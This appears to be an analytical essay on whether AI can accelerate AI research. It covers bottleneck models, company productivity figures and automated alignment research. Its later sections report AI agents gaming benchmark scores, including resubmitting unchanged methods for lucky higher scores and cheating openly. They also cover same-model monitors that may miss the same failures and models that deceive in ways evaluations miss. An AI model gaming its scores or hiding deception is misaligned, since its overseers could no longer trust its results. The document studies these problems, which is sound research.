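If two parts of training each use half the compute and AI makes the second ten times as efficient, training needs only 55% as much compute, which makes it 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making the second part a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and improving that part alone can never double the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern, in which progress speeds up and then stalls, a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component reaches its limit. For example, a GPU kernel that already runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity can at most double in speed.

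They expect larger boosts where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, than in choosing an architecture. They infer this from first principles and ask for data that would test it, so the third step of the argument is still a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law, which is also why a much faster GPU kernel may shorten a training run only a little.

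Another model describes how agents run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. The share of possible improvements still undiscovered is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find improvements. If λ is 0.6 and people have found nothing yet, agents can reduce the undiscovered share to 40%, however much anyone spends on them. If people have already found half of everything, agents can reduce it to 20%. Running the same agent again then adds almost nothing. Progress resumes when people find the harder improvements or when a better model raises λ.

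Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find it relatively hard to improve pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text, because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern. Two AI contributions saved about 1.2% and 0.9% of the training time by using faster library calls and combining GPU operations, whereas the optimizer Muon, which people invented, saved 21%. These examples date from before April 2026, and AI models have improved since. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, an agent could also find deeper ideas simply because it is more capable, even if checking them remains just as slow and expensive.

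Experiments take up much of the compute in AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models, and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce those models. It is unclear how much of that 90% went to comparing design choices.

### Ways around expensive checks

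Researchers can use small experiments to rule out most ideas and test only the remaining few at full size. Muon, for example, came out of the speedrun, which trains a small model, and developers have since used it in models with up to a trillion parameters. But in the earlier comparison of optimizers, Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as the models grew. Small experiments can therefore replace many large ones only when the gain is large or it is clear how the gain changes with model size.

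According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI has suddenly become very good, in which persistence uncovers many easy results. The comparison holds for faster code and for short training runs. It is less convincing for the design of large models. Persistence works in mathematics partly because a proof assistant can reject a thousand bad proofs with little computation, whereas testing each design for a large model would take a training run.

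A second way to make progress is to accept mistakes. The previous section described systems that kept improving although up to a fifth of the changes they accepted were not improvements. Noisy scores can still lead agents to choose worse solutions. In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions in which agents can win medals. The agents submitted whichever solution had the best validation score. Submitting the solution with the best hidden test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That somewhat overstates the loss, because luck also contributes to the best hidden test score.

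He et al. argue that feedback is the main bottleneck, and that agents can search better even if the final check takes as many resources as before. The idea comes from fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. Few inputs reveal a bug, but the fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reached and uses this to choose the next. On one program, a fuzzer that used such feedback to adjust its inputs satisfied 97.0% of the conditions that control which code runs, compared with 77.4% for random changes.

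In research, the corresponding signal might be whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. An agent comparing two optimizers could measure whether the new one damps noisy directions before starting a long run. He and colleagues report that an agent with signals of this kind found a hidden law in a simulated physics world, while agents that only optimized their fit to the data did not. They acknowledge that no one yet knows which signals predict real discoveries and that an agent can learn to game any signal it maximises, so they would keep the final test separate.

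Some errors show up later, when people use the result. Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website before they reached users. Those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time and came to light through use. Using the result exposes faults that cause visible damage. But if a developer picks an optimizer that makes a large model 1% worse, nothing crashes, and nobody sees the better model that a different optimizer would have produced.

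More compute also allows more experiments, but developers keep training larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. If both rates applied to one company, the number of full-size test runs it could do would fall by about a quarter each year. The second estimate rests on little data after 2024. It is also unclear whether experiments have to grow in step with the final model. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how well researchers can replace experimental compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call its evidence inconclusive.

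These objections weaken the argument without refuting it. Checks that take a lot of time or compute slow down part of AI research, but nobody has shown how large that part is or that it will stay the same size. In *Economics of recursive self improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) review several possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and skills that improve only some algorithms. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

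### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. The table lists their main figures. The first five rows are Anthropic's, and the last is OpenAI's, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it.

| Measure | Reported result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 | It depends on how slow the starting code is |
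| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | It counts lines, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output | Median of about 4 times the output without AI, from 130 employees in March 2026 | Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | A Claude model judged success, and the tasks changed over time |
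| Better next step than the researcher's | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong |
| Share of research compute spent on running coding models | 100 times as large after six months, reported in July 2026 | It measures use, and the share must have started at 1% or less |

Every figure points upwards, but none measures how much sooner a better model arrives. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this by following the feedback from one generation of models to the next. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. The condition for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or compute, is

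$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{efficiency per unit of research}} \times \;\; \varepsilon \;\; \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{index points per unit of efficiency}} > 1$$

The first number is 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last number means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The unknown ε is the increase in research effort from one more index point, and it has to exceed about 0.15. At that level, one more point raises research effort by 15%, which in time makes training about 15% more efficient and so adds roughly another point.

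The estimate of the actual value uses the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. The staff were estimating their own output, and people's work is only one input to research. The estimate also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a wider survey of technical workers. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be about 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues think each new point now adds more than earlier ones did, so the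 current value could be above the average.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. With the lower survey figures above, it would be too weak by a factor of about 3 to 7, so part of his disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues may depend on how much one trusts Anthropic's staff. According to a summary by Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay, Naam also argues that OpenAI's data suggest AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that research has diminishing returns, and that there was no sign in September 2026 that progress was accelerating.

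Later evidence challenges the last point. Noahpinion quotes a METR report on Anthropic's internal data, which found that AI progress there accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Woodhouse writes in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has acknowledged its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025, though this is a second-hand account of a cautious statement. Zvi writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many forecasters have changed their timelines in response to METR's report, so their new forecasts are not independent evidence for it.

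METR's report deserves more weight than the companies' own figures because outsiders examined the data, but others cannot repeat the analysis. The report also relies on Anthropic's internal index of AI ability. If that index consists of benchmark scores, like the public one, the report mainly shows faster progress on tasks that a computer can score. The argument about checking predicts this, so the report does not refute it.

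Progress can also accelerate without becoming self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI improvements feed back into further improvement with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In this model, improvements can begin to reinforce each other before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast for other reasons. The speed of progress alone therefore cannot settle whether it is self-sustaining.

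### Goals without a score

Checks that are easy to run could also change what researchers work on. In the apple-picking model, a developer first spends on agents, because they are cheaper, and returns to human research once the easy gains run out. Any neglect of harder work is temporary in this model because it assumes that all improvements count towards one measured goal. If nobody can measure a safety property, improving it produces no visible return, so nothing prompts the developer to fund that work again.

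Progress on many safety problems can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such problems, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and sent the scores to the agent, which never saw the test questions.

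A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean kept agents from neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

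The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. All ten improved the result on a benchmark the agents had not known about, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every problem. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize, so a single score was a poor substitute for the property it was meant to measure.

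The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues mention both points and do not present the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is less careful in its summary, which reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers 20%, and appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea.

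In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best attempt had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet 5 had guided its search with the same kind of simulated conversation used for scoring, so its score may be inflated. Neither figure covers problems outside the ten.

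Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating all used Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have missed the same things.

The study acknowledges that it covers the part of safety research where checking is easiest. It raises the concern that safety will improve more slowly than ability, because the more serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would need a long run. Some dangerous failures may also have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet.

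In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider research tasks that have no reliable score, such as deciding whether the combined evidence shows that a system is safe. They expect AI-written research on these tasks to contain systematic errors that nobody notices, because training and selection remove the mistakes that human reviewers catch and leave those they miss. The agents' mistakes may also look different from human ones, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to judge.

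The agents also share their training, so they may make the same mistake. Suppose five studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same false assumption, that chance can be one in ten. The post version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that an overall assessment that ignores such correlations can be wrong even if each piece of evidence is correct.

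Early experience supports some of these concerns. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated openly, and the scores they optimized often failed to capture the purpose of the task. Three case studies cannot show how common these problems are, but all three were empirical projects with a score, which should have been easier to check than other kinds.

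The main reply is that agents can help make the harder work checkable. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using them to run many experiments on evaluation itself, such as tests of ways to supervise AI or detect whether a model is secretly working against its developers. Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong study similarly concludes that the bottleneck in safety research is moving from running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without overfitting.

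This is a sensible use of the agents, and people can check part of the result. Researchers can train a model to deceive in a known way, then see whether a new evaluation detects it. If it doesn't, the evaluation has failed, whoever designed it. But success shows only that the evaluation detects the kind of deception the researchers thought of, and a more capable model may deceive in other ways.
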